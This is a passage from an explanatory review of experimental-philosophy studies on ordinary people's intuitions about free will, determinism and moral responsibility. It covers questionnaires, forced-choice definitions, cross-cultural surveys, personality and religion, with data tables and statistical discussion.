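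Murray conceded that inconsistent answers alone do not show that people lack a concept. He thinks ordinary people clearly have concepts of love and happiness but may have no concept of nuclear fission, and that socialism is a borderline case. Knobe said he was open to either explanation. But he pointed out that people also seem to have conflicting intuitions about other philosophical problems, such as the Ship of Theseus, so the conflict about free will may not depend on anything special about determinism.

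Knobe and Murray were partly discussing different contradictions. Knobe's hypothesis concerns conflicting judgments about whether a determined person is free, whereas Murray's participants contradicted themselves about what could happen in the story. Knobe thinks ordinary people have the same intuitions as a philosopher who finds free will puzzling. But such a philosopher would not say both that Jeremy's choice is not his own and that another choice was open to him, so Murray's explanation fits these answers better. Knobe's explanation better fits the answers about being the ultimate source of one's decisions, because a person can be torn about whether acting on her own values is enough without having any concept of determinism.

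### What people who understand the story should say

Inarimori and colleagues distinguish several possibilities. Most people may have only compatibilist intuitions, only incompatibilist ones, both, or neither. The population may also be divided, with each person having one of the two intuitions but no majority for either. According to the review, natural compatibilism is probably correct if most people who avoid bypassing and intrusion give compatibilist answers, and natural incompatibilism if most give incompatibilist ones. The table extends this reasoning to the other possibilities, for people who pass every comprehension check.

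| Intuitions | Answers when each person gets one question | Answers when the same person gets an abstract and a concrete question |
|---|---|---|
| Most people have only compatibilist ones | A clear compatibilist majority | Most people are compatibilist both times |
| Most people have only incompatibilist ones | A clear incompatibilist majority | Most people are incompatibilist both times |
| The population is divided | No clear majority | Each person is consistent, but people differ from each other |
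| Most people have both | Either answer may be more common, depending on the question | Many people change their answer, or accept both if allowed to |
| Most people have neither | Few people pass without training, and their answers show no stable pattern | The same person's answers show no stable pattern |

An even split on a single yes-or-no question could mean that the population is divided or that most people have both intuitions. In Murray and colleagues' study, participants who avoided both intrusion and bypassing were undecided about free will on average, which fits either possibility. But they leaned clearly towards holding the agent responsible, as natural compatibilism predicts. Inarimori and colleagues point out that most people could be compatibilists about responsibility and incompatibilists about free will.

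The review also describes evidence from another topic that people's intuitions can differ between abstract and concrete questions. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong studied a sceptical argument that every belief needs a justification, which itself needs a justification, and so on without end. He found that people generally accept the argument in the abstract but reject it when it concerns a particular case. He thinks abstract and concrete intuitions about free will conflict in the same way, and that neither is an error.

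The predictions in the table assume that a convinced incompatibilist could pass the comprehension checks. But one of Murray and colleagues' bypassing statements is that it is not up to Jeremy whether he robs the bank, and many incompatibilists would agree because they think nothing is up to us in a determined world. Excluding everyone who agrees could therefore remove genuine incompatibilists and make the remaining participants look more compatibilist. Murray and colleagues reply that, in an earlier study, people who agreed with this statement also tended to agree that Jeremy's wants and beliefs have no effect on what he does. But an incompatibilist who agrees with this might mean only that Jeremy's wants have no independent effect, as Björnsson noted about similar statements.

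Training could help show whether people lack intuitions about determinism only because they do not understand it. In a 2013 study by Deery, Bedke and Nichols, participants read a definition of complete causation and some examples, and could continue only if they correctly answered true-or-false questions about the examples. If people still felt drawn to both answers after such training, this would support Knobe. If most settled on one answer, they might have had that intuition all along, or the training might have given it to them. Inarimori and colleagues warn that understanding determinism may require advanced philosophical training, in which case the people who pass every check would no longer be the ordinary people researchers want to study.

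## What scales, forced choices and interviews add to the stories

Almost every result so far depends on a story. Participants have to read a paragraph about an imaginary world, accept a claim about human decisions that most of them reject, keep it in mind and then judge someone in that world. Because many of them misread the story, some researchers have instead asked people directly what they think free will is. Others have interviewed people about their answers.

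### The Free Will Inventory

Psychologists had written questionnaires about free will decades earlier, but few of these could show whether someone was a compatibilist. In *The free will inventory*, Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues (2014) criticise a 1982 scale by Viney and colleagues, who told participants that determinism denies free will and asked them to place themselves between the two, so a compatibilist who accepted both could not say so. A later questionnaire, the FAD-Plus, measures the two beliefs separately, but three of the seven statements it uses to measure belief in free will are about responsibility, for example that criminals are totally responsible for the bad things they do.

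Nadelhoffer and colleagues tried new statements on four samples of Americans recruited online and tested the final version on a fifth sample of 330. They kept statements that people answered similarly, which suggests that people think they express the same idea. In two of the first three rounds, people answered statements about determinism much as they answered statements about fate, so the researchers dropped the ones about fate. The first part of the finished inventory has three subscales of five statements each.

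| Subscale | Two of its statements, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Free will | People can always do otherwise. People ultimately have complete control over their decisions and actions. |
| Determinism | Given how things were at the Big Bang, everything after it can happen in only one way. Earlier events completely determined every event, including human decisions. |
| Dualism | Each person has a non-physical essence. The human mind is more than a complicated biological machine. |

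People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and each subscale score is the average of five ratings. Someone who rates the free will statements 6, 7, 4, 5 and 5 scores 5.4. An average above the midpoint of 4 counts as belief in free will.

These scores measure how strongly people believe in free will but not what they think it is. A libertarian would score high on free will and low on determinism, but so would a compatibilist who thinks quantum physics has refuted determinism. In the sample of 330, the two scores were uncorrelated, and both kinds of people could have contributed to that result.

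The second part therefore contains fourteen statements about what free will and responsibility involve. One defines free will as the unconditional ability to choose differently, even if everything leading up to the choice were exactly the same. Another defines it as the ability to choose based on one's beliefs and desires, so that different beliefs or desires would have led to a different choice. Their average ratings were 5.44 and 5.45. People also tended to agree that we could have free will even if scientists discovered all the laws that govern human behaviour (5.39).

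Nadelhoffer and colleagues think the statement about the unconditional ability may help to identify libertarians, because people who agreed with it more tended to believe in determinism slightly less. But the correlation was only −0.11, and agreement with the compatibilist definition had a similar correlation with belief in determinism (−0.12). If the first correlation is a sign of libertarianism, we would not expect the second. The researchers take no side, and conclude that defenders of natural compatibilism and natural incompatibilism both have "some explaining to do".

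### Choosing between two definitions

People who accept two definitions of free will may still prefer one. In *Piercing the Smoke Screen*, a study of whether Christianity encourages incompatibilism, Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer made participants choose. On the first definition, a person with free will could have chosen differently, "but only if" something beforehand, such as her desires or her situation, had been different. On the second, she could have chosen differently "even if" everything beforehand had been exactly the same. The first describes a conditional ability to do otherwise, and the second an unconditional one, which determinism rules out.

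In one online sample of Americans, 151 of 190 people (79.5%) chose the second, incompatibilist definition. In another, 129 of 188 (69%) did. The 95% intervals, by Wilson's method, are about 73% to 85% and 62% to 75%, so these majorities are very unlikely to be due to chance. These results are some of the clearest evidence for natural incompatibilism, and participants did not have to understand a story about another universe to give their answers.

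But the wording may have favoured the second definition. "But only if" introduces a restriction, while "even if" removes one, so a person who values freedom might pick the second because it offers more freedom. The compatibilist definition in the inventory sounds more attractive, since it mentions choosing based on one's own beliefs and desires. Nobody seems to have tested whether people would still prefer the incompatibilist definition to that one.

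The question also leaves out compatibilists who, like Frankfurt, think that responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise. People who choose the second definition may prefer the more demanding kind of freedom but also accept a lesser kind. To show that they are incompatibilists, researchers would have to find that they also deny free will to people who lack the unconditional ability.

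In the 2004 survey about difficult decisions, by contrast, most people chose the conditional ability. People may understand the phrase "free will" differently from how they understand their own past choices.

### Agreeing with both sides

Deery, Davis and Carey (2014) argue in *The Free-Will Intuitions Scale and the question of natural compatibilism* that the debate over natural compatibilism rests on a mistaken assumption that ordinary people's intuitions are all of one kind. Compatibilism and incompatibilism cannot both be true, but a person can be drawn to both. Experiments that make people choose between them record only the stronger inclination.

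They illustrate the problem with 100 imaginary participants. Fifty find answer A clearly better than B. The other fifty cannot decide and choose at random, so 25 pick A and 25 pick B. The researcher would then report that 75% have intuition A, although half the sample had no preference. A scale from "definitely A" to "definitely B" would not solve this problem, because a person who chooses the middle might accept both answers or neither.

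Deery and colleagues therefore asked people to rate each view separately. They developed their scale using four online samples of 250 people, and arrived at eight subscales of four or five statements each. Four of the subscales concern free will, which the researchers divide into the ability to do otherwise and being the source of one's actions. One incompatibilist statement about the ability to do otherwise is that I could have bought a different dish soap even if none of my preferences or desires had been different. In the matching compatibilist statements, a person would have chosen differently only if something, such as her desires, had been different. The table gives the average ratings from the final sample, on a scale from 1 to 7.

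| Subscale | Average |
|---|---|
| Moral responsibility | 5.73 |
| Being the source of one's actions, compatibilist | 5.12 |
| Ability to do otherwise, compatibilist | 5.06 |
| Being the source of one's actions, incompatibilist | 4.86 |
| Ability to do otherwise, incompatibilist | 4.27 |
| Determinism by recent causes | 4.06 |
| Determinism by distant causes | 3.08 |
| Fatalism | 2.95 |

All four views of free will averaged above the midpoint. Participants rejected fatalism and determinism by distant causes, so they were not simply agreeing with everything. But the averages cannot show that the same people held both compatibilist and incompatibilist views. On the ability to do otherwise, participants who agreed more with the compatibilist statements agreed slightly less with the incompatibilist ones (a correlation of −0.16), so some of the mixed result may come from differences between people.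 The evidence that the same people held both views is stronger for being the source of one's actions, where the correlation was 0.46. This is the part of the study that Knobe re-analysed.

Even there, agreeing with both may not be a contradiction. The incompatibilist statements require that a person had the final say about her values or reasons. Some compatibilists would accept this requirement but think that a person can meet it in a determined world by reflecting on and endorsing her values. Deery and colleagues consider a similar possibility but doubt that it explains the overall pattern, because people also tended to agree with two statements that directly contradict each other.

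People clearly preferred the compatibilist statements about the ability to do otherwise. Deery and colleagues predicted that most people would also favour compatibilism if they had to choose, but most people favoured incompatibilism in the forced choice between definitions. The scale mostly describes particular choices, such as which soap to buy or which job to take, whereas in the forced choice people had to choose between general definitions. This difference resembles the one between concrete and abstract stories, although none of these statements describes a crime or an imaginary universe.

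The scale also suggests that the way determinism is described may affect people's answers. People who agreed more that the state of the universe millions of years ago makes our decisions happen as they do agreed less with the statements about moral responsibility (−0.42). Agreement that a person's thoughts or brain processes just before a decision make it happen was almost unrelated to responsibility (−0.06). The philosophical question is the same whether the determining causes are recent or distant, so Deery and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that Nichols and Knobe might have found more compatibilist answers if they had described recent causes. A compatibilist could welcome this suggestion, but an incompatibilist could reply that describing recent causes lets people forget that those causes have causes too.

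### Listening to people answer

In *Is compatibilism intuitive?*, Lim and Chen (2018) challenged the evidence for natural compatibilism more directly. They argued that Nahmias and his collaborators described determinism in ways that are not conceptually equivalent, so it is risky to draw a single conclusion from the results. In the story about Fred and Barney, genes and environment completely cause people's beliefs and values, but a libertarian could accept this and still hold that Fred could have chosen not to keep the wallet. In Jill's universe, by contrast, the same conditions and laws always produce the same decision. So someone who calls both Fred and Jill free has accepted freedom under determinism only in Jill's case.

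Lim and Chen also held short interviews and used them to make a small change to the survey. They believe this change gives better access to people's intuitions, and they think their work undermines the claim that ordinary intuitions are generally compatibilist.

Kyle Thompson's interviews about Jill, described in *Studying Free Will and Moral Responsibility Over Zoom*, show that a yes or no answer can hide the reasoning behind it. Participants thought aloud while they read the story and then answered questions about their reasoning. One man first said that Jill acted freely, but later asked to change his answer because he had been thinking of our universe instead of hers. A survey would have counted him as a compatibilist. Another participant said that it was not fair to hold Jill responsible, but that people in her universe might blame her if they did not know that her decisions were predetermined.

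A third participant was asked about John, who commits a murder in a similar universe. She first said that he has free will, then said that he does not, because events there fall "like dominoes". She still wanted to blame him. Her answer fits Knobe's view that people have both intuitions, and it shows how the intuition a survey records could depend on the order of a person's thoughts.

Thompson does not report how common such answers were, so we cannot use these examples to correct the survey percentages. Interviews may also change people's views. A follow-up question can lead someone to notice a misreading, as it did for the man who had placed Jill in our universe, but it can also persuade them of a new view. Someone who becomes an incompatibilist only after several questions about what the past makes inevitable may not have been one to begin with.

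### Whether general beliefs predict answers about stories

People's scores on free will scales only weakly predict how they judge a determined agent, which suggests that scales and stories don't measure the same thing. In the first of five experiments in *Experimental philosophy of actual and counterfactual free will intuitions* (2015), 106 people's scores for belief in free will on the FAD-Plus had a correlation of only 0.13 with their judgments about whether a person acted freely in a determined world. The scores accounted for less than 2% of the variation in these judgments (0.13² ≈ 0.017). In the later experiments, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.35.

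Feldman and Chandrashekar (2018), in *Laypersons’ Beliefs and Intuitions About Free Will and Determinism*, found an even weaker connection. They measured the free will beliefs of 346 Americans and gave each person one of three descriptions of a universe. Two came from Nichols and Knobe, one in which human decisions are completely caused and one in which they are not. The third left this unclear. Participants then used scales from 0 to 5 to rate what life in that universe would be like.

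| Average rating | Determined | Unclear | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to our universe | 1.80 | 2.87 | 3.45 |
| Possibility of happiness | 2.14 | 3.24 | 3.69 |
| Possibility and value of learning | 2.51 | 3.55 | 4.00 |
| Moral responsibility | 2.35 | 3.13 | 3.77 |

People's beliefs about free will had a weak effect on the first three ratings and no detectable effect on responsibility. A compatibilist and a libertarian can agree equally strongly with statements on the belief scale, such as "I have free will", so the scale was unlikely to show who would excuse people in a determined universe.

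Nichols and Knobe found that over 90% of people think our universe is more like the undetermined one. The third, unclear universe helps test whether they chose it only because they were unsure. People rated the undetermined universe as more like ours than the unclear one, which suggests that they reject determinism about decisions with some confidence.

The responsibility rating calls for caution because people also thought learning and happiness less possible when decisions were determined, although determinism prevents neither. Some may have imagined a universe in which nothing people do matters, which would also lead them to deny responsibility. Even so, the average responsibility rating was close to the midpoint of 2.5, and answers varied more than in the other universes.

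Wisniewski, Deutschländer and Haynes (2019), in *Free will beliefs are better predicted by dualism than determinism beliefs*, found that people endorsed libertarian definitions of free will. They also found that people who believed more in free will tended to believe more in determinism, whereas consistent libertarians should believe less in it.

### Responsible without free will

Many of these questionnaires assume that people judge free will and responsibility together. The free will subscale of the FAD-Plus mixes statements about both, so Stinnett, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) used data from 1,700 participants to split it in two in *Distinguishing free will from moral responsibility when measuring free will beliefs*. Most philosophers hold that nobody can be responsible without free will. If ordinary people disagree, we can learn little about their views on one from a study that measures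 only the other.

Figdor and Phelan (2015), in *Is Free Will Necessary For Moral Responsibility?*, asked people about neuroscientists who expect to discover exactly how brain processes cause our decisions. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement was 3.56 that we would have free will and 4.25 that we should be held responsible. They followed up on this difference with yes-or-no questions about a story in which brain processes completely cause every decision and have complete causes themselves, but scientists will never be able to predict our decisions any better than they can today. The example decision was to eat a banana, except in the last study, where it was to cheat at poker.

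| Who answered | Question about responsibility | Yes to free will | Yes to responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups (128 people) | Should we be held responsible? | 60% | 84% |
| Same people (108) | Should we be held responsible? | 65% | 76% |
| Same people (104) | Are we responsible? | 61% | 65% |
| Same people, poker (101) | Are we responsible? | 63% | 73% |

The difference in the third row was not statistically significant. Someone can think that society should hold people responsible, perhaps to deter crime, without thinking that they deserve blame. When the researchers removed "should", the difference mostly disappeared, and it returned when the example was a minor wrong. The order of the questions also mattered. In the poker study, 29 of the 48 people who answered the free will question first said yes to free will, and 36 said yes to responsibility. Of the 53 who answered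 the responsibility question first, 35 said yes to free will and 38 to responsibility, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Figdor and Phelan's data support a weaker claim than their conclusion that ordinary people do not think free will is necessary for responsibility. In the poker study, 37 people denied free will. The reported test results imply that 26 of them also denied responsibility, while 11 still said we are responsible. Some of those 11 may have denied only a very demanding kind of free will while thinking that responsibility requires a lesser kind. The researchers did not ask what participants meant by "free will". They also did not compare this story with one in which decisions lack complete causes, so the studies do not show how determinism affects judgments about free will or responsibility.

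Averaging ratings of free will and responsibility can be misleading even if people only occasionally answer the two differently. Nahmias and Murray averaged ratings of responsibility, free will and blame, and counted people as compatibilists if their average was above 3.5, the middle of the scale. Someone who answers 5, 2 and 5 averages 4 and counts as a compatibilist, while someone who answers 4, 1 and 4 averages 3 and counts as an incompatibilist. Yet both agree that people can be responsible and deserve blame, both deny free will, and they differ only in how strongly they hold these views.

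Averaging two judgments can also produce a majority when only one of them has majority support. In Cova's re-analysis, 62% leaned towards responsibility and 48% towards free will. Averaging these figures would give 55%, which hides the almost even split about free will.

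## Differences between countries and personalities

A percentage for a whole sample also combines people who may differ in lasting ways. Most participants in the early studies were American students, so the majority answers might reflect American culture rather than how people in general think. Even within one country, people with different personalities might consistently give different answers.

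### The abstract question in four countries

For *Is Belief in Free Will a Cultural Universal?* (2010), Sarkissian, Chatterjee and colleagues gave 231 undergraduates in four countries Nichols and Knobe's descriptions of Universe A and Universe B. Nichols and Knobe were both on the team. The students chose which universe is more like ours, then said whether a person in the deterministic Universe A can be fully morally responsible. Those in India and Hong Kong attended English-speaking universities and answered in English, while those in Colombia read a Spanish translation. The last column of the table gives 95% Wilson intervals, which exclude the few students who skipped a question.

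| Sample | Students | Our universe is like B (undetermined) | Nobody in A can be fully responsible | Interval for the incompatibilist share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66 | 82% | 75% | 63% to 84% |
| India | 55 | 85% | 72% | 59% to 82% |
| Hong Kong | 40 | 65% | 63% | 47% to 76% |
| Colombia | 70 | 77% | 68% | 56% to 78% |

Most students in every sample gave the incompatibilist answer to the abstract question, so it is unlikely that students in any of these places are overwhelmingly compatibilist about it. The differences between samples were not statistically significant, but the samples were too small to rule out moderate differences between countries. The 95% interval for the difference between the United States and Hong Kong, for example, runs from about −5 to +30 percentage points.

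Sarkissian and colleagues acknowledge that university students everywhere have been exposed to Western ideas, and that people with less exposure might answer differently. They reply that psychologists have often found cultural differences between university students, so finding none here is still striking. That is reasonable, but it tells us little about people who never went to university.

The students might also have agreed because they all misread the same description. If the description of Universe A makes Americans think of bypassing, it could do the same to Indians and Colombians. The researchers cite an unpublished 2008 study by Misenheimer in which people still gave incompatibilist answers when the wording no longer suggested that decisions "had to happen". This makes fatalistic wording a less likely cause but does not rule out bypassing.

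One explanation that Sarkissian and colleagues propose for the agreement resembles the bypassing hypothesis. People everywhere might innately tend to hold others responsible only for behaviour that comes from their minds. They might then conclude, perhaps wrongly, that behaviour completely caused by earlier events must come from physical processes instead. The researchers find this more plausible than an innate principle of incompatibilism, which would not explain why a substantial minority of people give compatibilist answers.

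They also consider explanations based on experience. People in every culture find each other hard to predict, and their own choices may feel undetermined to them. If everyone they hold responsible seems undetermined, they may infer that responsibility requires indeterminism. The researchers do not think they can decide between these explanations from their data.

Of the students who thought our own universe is determined, 61% gave the compatibilist answer, and the reported figures imply that about 22% of the others did. Sarkissian and colleagues infer that people who became convinced of determinism would not give up moral responsibility. But people who already think determinism is compatible with moral responsibility may find determinism easier to accept. Roskies and Nichols's experiment is better evidence for the prediction, because they randomly assigned students to read that scientists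 had accepted determinism about our world or about another one.

### Two murders in twenty countries

Hannikainen and colleagues' 2019 survey was much larger, with 5,268 participants across 20 countries and 16 languages. Each participant read one of two stories about a murder. One is Nichols and Knobe's story about Bill, who kills his family in a determined universe. The other is a version of Frankfurt's story, in which Martin's friend Adam is having an affair with Martin's wife. Scientists have secretly implanted a chip in Martin's brain and will use it to make him kill Adam if he decides not to. Martin decides to kill Adam, so the scientists never interfere.

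Neither man could have avoided the killing, but the researchers regard only Martin as the ultimate source of what he did, because Bill's decision results from events going back to the beginning of the universe. Comparing answers about the two men should therefore show how much people care about whether someone is the source of an action when he has no alternative.

Participants said whether the man acted freely, then rated from 1 to 7 how much control he had, how blameworthy he was and how much punishment he deserved. The researchers excluded those who failed a comprehension check (31% of those who read about Bill and about one in eight of those who read about Martin). That left 1,645 answers about Bill and 2,525 about Martin.

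| | Acted freely | Control | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill (no alternatives, not the ultimate source) | 47% | 3.31 | 4.67 | 5.04 |
| Martin (no alternatives, but the source) | 82% | 5.00 | 5.90 | 5.99 |

On average, people thought Bill deserved blame and punishment, although slightly more than half denied that he acted freely. The answers about Martin support Frankfurt's claim that a person can be free and responsible without alternatives. The comparison between the two men is less certain, because their stories also differ in length and motive. Martin's story leaves open whether his decision had earlier causes, so readers had to assume that it began with him. The researchers also excluded participants unequally, which could have distorted the comparison, but the difference remained when they included everyone.

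Where people lived accounted for 6% to 8% of the variation in their ratings of Bill's control, blame and punishment, after allowing for age and gender. Most of the variation was between people in the same place. When the researchers grouped the locations into Asia, Europe, the Middle East and the Americas, they found no reliable differences between regions in whether people thought Bill acted freely.

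Regions differed more clearly in how people compared the two men. In Europe, the Middle East and the Americas, participants generally considered Martin freer than Bill and more deserving of blame. In mainland China, Hong Kong, India and Indonesia, ratings of blame and punishment did not differ significantly between the two. Asian participants blamed Martin less than people elsewhere did, but they blamed Bill more than Europeans and Middle Easterners did.

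The researchers suggest that people in Asia pay more attention to the circumstances behind an action. In an earlier study of a medicine mix-up at a children's hospital, Americans often said a worker had been careless, while Chinese participants tended to blame the hospital for failing to check its staff. Someone who sees outside pressures behind every crime may think it unimportant whether a particular criminal was the ultimate source of his act. This could explain why Asian participants judged Bill and Martin alike, but not why they blamed Bill more than Europeans did. The researchers did not measure how participants explained behaviour, so another cultural difference could be the cause.

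Translation also weakens the comparison between languages. *The weirdness of belief in free will* compares the English expression "free will" with its dictionary equivalents and finds that the Lithuanian one refers to the same concept, but the Chinese, Hindi and Mongolian ones do not. Questions about whether someone acted "freely" may raise similar difficulties. Ratings of blame and punishment are probably safer to compare, which is why Cova prefers them.

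### A shared conflict or a cultural difference

Knobe (2021), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, considers two explanations for the nearly even split over whether Bill acted freely. Some cultures could be overwhelmingly compatibilist and others overwhelmingly incompatibilist, or people within every culture could be divided. Knobe favours the second explanation and suggests that something basic in human psychology may make free will confusing everywhere.

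Edouard Machery, who helped design the 20-country survey, and Stephen Stich disagree with Knobe's general view that philosophical intuitions vary little between groups. *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition* (Stich and Machery 2023) calls an earlier statement of that view "seriously mistaken" and says that it misrepresents the research. In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe replies that groups can differ to a statistically significant degree and still share a pattern. For example, young children do not answer exactly as adults do, but the most interesting result may be how similar their answers are.

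The data on free will partly support each side. Judgments of Bill's freedom differed only slightly between regions, which fits Knobe's view. But the pattern of judgments also differed, since people in several Asian countries did not judge Martin more harshly than Bill, while people elsewhere did.

### Why the two surveys do not contradict each other

Most students in the four-country study denied that anyone in a determined universe could be fully responsible, while people in the 20-country study tended to blame Bill. The abstract-concrete contrast would predict both results. The questions also differed in strength. Someone could rate Bill's blameworthiness at 5 out of 7 and still deny that he is *fully* responsible. Hannikainen and colleagues also excluded people who failed a check on the determinism in the story, whereas the students in the four-country study did not have to pass one.

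Neither survey can show whether the contrast between abstract and concrete questions is equally large in different countries. The four-country study used only the abstract question, and the 20-country study used only concrete ones. Because of a technical problem in the 20-country study, nobody in Colombia read about Bill. Subtracting one survey's results from the other's would mix the effect of the question with differences in samples, wording and exclusions.

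A better study would assign people in each country at random to an abstract or a concrete question about the same universe. For each country k, researchers could then calculate

Dₖ = Cₖ − Aₖ

where Cₖ is the share of compatibilist answers to the concrete question and Aₖ the share for the abstract one. In Nichols and Knobe's original American study, D was 72 − 14 = 58 points. If D were similar everywhere, this would support Knobe's idea of a shared conflict. If it were near zero in some country, people there might be natural compatibilists or natural incompatibilists even if Americans are neither.

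Such a study would need fairly large samples. If the shares are around 30% and 70%, and D differs by 20 points between two countries, researchers would need about 165 people for each question in each country to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could also record participants' religion, another proposed source of incompatibilist answers.

### Extraverts and introverts

Since people in the same country disagree so much, some researchers have looked for personality traits that predict their answers. *Extraversion and compatibilist intuitions* (Feltz and Cokely, 2019) combined 25 studies with 2,811 participants and found that extraverts tend to give more compatibilist answers than introverts.

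They first reported this in a 2009 study, in which 58 people read that earlier events completely cause our thoughts, desires and plans, and that John kills his wife so that he can marry his lover. Participants rated how much they agreed that the decision was up to him, that he made it of his own free will and that he was responsible. Average agreement ranged from 5.05 to 5.65 out of 7. The most extraverted quarter gave ratings 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations higher than the least extraverted quarter, who were roughly neutral about John's freedom.

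Comparing only the extremes makes the effect look large. In the meta-analysis, the average correlation between extraversion and compatibilist answers was about 0.19, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.24. Extraversion therefore accounts for less than 4% of the variation in answers (0.19² ≈ 0.036). If both measures follow a normal distribution, the probability that someone in the more extraverted half of a group is also in its more compatibilist half is

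1/2 + arcsin(0.19)/π ≈ 0.56

so about 56% of the more extraverted people would be in the more compatibilist half, compared with 44% of the less extraverted. The effect is small but consistent, and eight of the 25 studies were unpublished, which reduces the risk that it comes from publication bias.

The correlation with extraversion was 0.22 for highly emotional acts such as murder, but only 0.09, and not statistically significant, for mild acts and general questions. The two intervals overlap, so the true difference may be smaller. A later experiment with 127 people found a similar pattern, with correlations of 0.32 for a highly emotional act and −0.06 for a mild one. This may be because extraverts care more about social harmony and so react more strongly to someone who seriously violates it. If so, extraversion may be more closely related to how people respond to crimes than to their general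 view of determinism.

The association with extraversion was weaker in the 20-country survey. Extraverts were slightly more likely to say that Bill acted freely (a correlation of 0.09) and that he had control (0.11), but they did not blame or punish him significantly more. Hannikainen and colleagues also gave participants three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, participants had to work out how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. The answer is five minutes, but many people say 100.

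People who solved more of these puzzles were less likely to call Bill free (a correlation of −0.16) and blamed him less (−0.12). They blamed Martin slightly more, so they were not simply more lenient. These correlations are small too, but reflection may help people notice what determinism implies about the source of Bill's act.

The researchers suggest that this reflective style largely explains the link with extraversion, since extraverts solved fewer puzzles, but their figures make this doubtful. Among people who read about Bill, the correlation between extraversion and puzzle scores was only −0.13. Reflection therefore accounts for only about (−0.13) × (−0.16) ≈ 0.02 of the 0.09 correlation between extraversion and calling Bill free.

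### What a majority can hide

Suppose 70% of a sample say that a determined agent is not responsible. Everyone might be somewhat unsure, with a 70% chance of giving this answer on any occasion, or 70% of people might always give it and the rest never. Researchers can't distinguish these cases with a single question, but they can with two similar ones. If everyone were unsure and answered each question independently, 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% would give different answers to the two questions, compared with none if everyone had a settled view.

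In 2009 Feltz, Cokely and Nadelhoffer asked the same people about both the rapist and the tax cheat in a determined universe. On responsibility, 67% gave incompatibilist answers about both men, only 8% gave mixed answers, and the remaining quarter apparently gave compatibilist answers about both, so calling the group incompatibilist would misrepresent a sizeable minority. The low rate of mixed answers is much closer to what we would expect from settled views, although some participants may have repeated their first answer just to be consistent.

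Extraversion can explain only a little of this disagreement. A correlation of 0.19 would be far too small to produce the difference between Nichols and Knobe's abstract and concrete results, even if one study had recruited only extraverts and another only introverts. The fact that people answer consistently about the rapist and the tax cheat also doesn't show that they would answer an abstract question the same way, because both stories describe a particular man.

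## Religion as an explanation of incompatibilist intuitions

Personality explains only a little of the disagreement about free will among people in the same country, and some philosophers have suggested that religion might explain more. On this hypothesis, Christianity has taught people in Western countries a libertarian idea of free will, so many of them are incompatibilists before they encounter any philosophy. Several Christian doctrines seem to require libertarian freedom. But in two surveys designed to test the hypothesis, Christians were less likely than other people to choose an incompatibilist definition of free will.

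### Souls, sin and a blameless God

The philosopher Manuel Vargas set out a version of the hypothesis in a 2013 book. Libertarians have to explain how a choice can escape determination by earlier physical events without being merely random. Someone who believes in souls can answer that a soul might make choices that no physical event causes. Vargas therefore thought that libertarian freedom could seem "a reasonable corollary to a dualistic metaphysics". Dualism is the belief that the mind or soul is distinct from the body. As Murray and colleagues explain in *Piercing the Smoke Screen*, Christians already accept that the world contains more than physical things, so they need to add less to their beliefs to accept libertarian freedom.

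Christian teaching about sin gives a second reason. Christians believe that God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good, yet the world contains evil. According to the free will defence, which the philosopher Alvin Plantinga developed, God gave people free will and is not to blame when they misuse it. This defence needs libertarian freedom, because if people could be free in a determined world, God could have chosen laws and initial conditions that led everyone to freely act well. The doctrine of hell raises a similar problem, since it seems unjust to damn people for acts that God made inevitable.

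Vargas (2014), in *The Runeberg Problem*, applied a related idea to philosophers, arguing that libertarianism is largely a product of motivated reasoning by people who believe in God. In *Free Will and Theism*, a review of the essay collection containing Vargas's chapter, Hunt (2017) reports that philosophers who believe in God are significantly more likely than atheist philosophers to be libertarians. Only a small minority of philosophers are libertarians. In PhilPapers' surveys of the profession, about 14% accepted or leaned towards libertarianism in 2009 and 13% in 2020, while around 60% favoured compatibilism both times.

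Hunt thinks Vargas's worry is exaggerated. The main arguments for libertarianism, such as van Inwagen's, do not mention God, so anyone can assess them on their merits. Vargas's explanation also does not cover the 42% of libertarians who do not believe in God. T. J. Mawson, another contributor to the collection, argues that the influence runs the other way, because libertarianism should make belief in God more attractive. Hunt adds that libertarianism arguably fits our ordinary intuitions best, so the popularity of compatibilism among atheists may need explaining instead. This last reply assumes that ordinary people are incompatibilists. It would also be weaker if Christianity had produced their intuitions, because Vargas could then be suspicious of those intuitions too.

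Even if Vargas is right about philosophers, his claim may not hold for churchgoers. Philosophers understand what the free will defence requires, but many believers may never have considered whether it would work in a deterministic world. Hunt notes that Protestant theologians have recently turned towards Calvinism, which emphasises God's control over everything that happens, and infers that libertarianism goes with belief in God among philosophers but not among believers in general.

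### Christian reasons for compatibilism

Many Christian thinkers have been compatibilists. Murray and colleagues list Augustine, Aquinas, Luther, Calvin, Hobbes, Locke, Leibniz and Jonathan Edwards, although scholars dispute some of these labels, particularly for Aquinas. Calvin taught that God ordains everything that happens and that sinners still deserve blame. The Catholic Church has avoided taking sides. It declined to settle a dispute between Dominicans and Jesuits about how God's grace can be effective without taking away free will, and in 1611 and 1625 it prohibited further discussion. It officially teaches that people have free will but does not define free will.

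Not all Christians accept dualism either. Hobbes thought that everything real is material, and the Catholic catechism describes soul and body as forming a single nature rather than two natures joined together.

In a footnote to the first experimental paper, Nahmias and colleagues suggested that religion might even make people more compatibilist. They wondered whether some participants had already reconciled free will with God's foreknowledge, and so were less troubled by the supercomputer that predicts Jeremy's robbery. They had asked participants how religious they were but had not yet compared this with their other answers. If the conjecture is correct, the Jeremy story may overstate how compatibilist people are about determinism in general. But the conjecture could not explain the similar answers about Jill and the twins, because nobody predicts anything in those stories.

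### Christians compared with everyone else

Murray and colleagues derived three predictions from the hypothesis that Christianity encourages incompatibilism:

1. People who believe more strongly in dualism believe more strongly in free will.
2. People who prefer an incompatibilist definition of free will are more dualist than people who prefer a compatibilist one.
3. Christians are more likely than others to be dualists and incompatibilists.

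They tested these predictions on 190 Americans recruited online and then on another 188. Participants made the forced choice between two definitions of free will and completed the Free Will Inventory. At the end, they chose their religion from a list.

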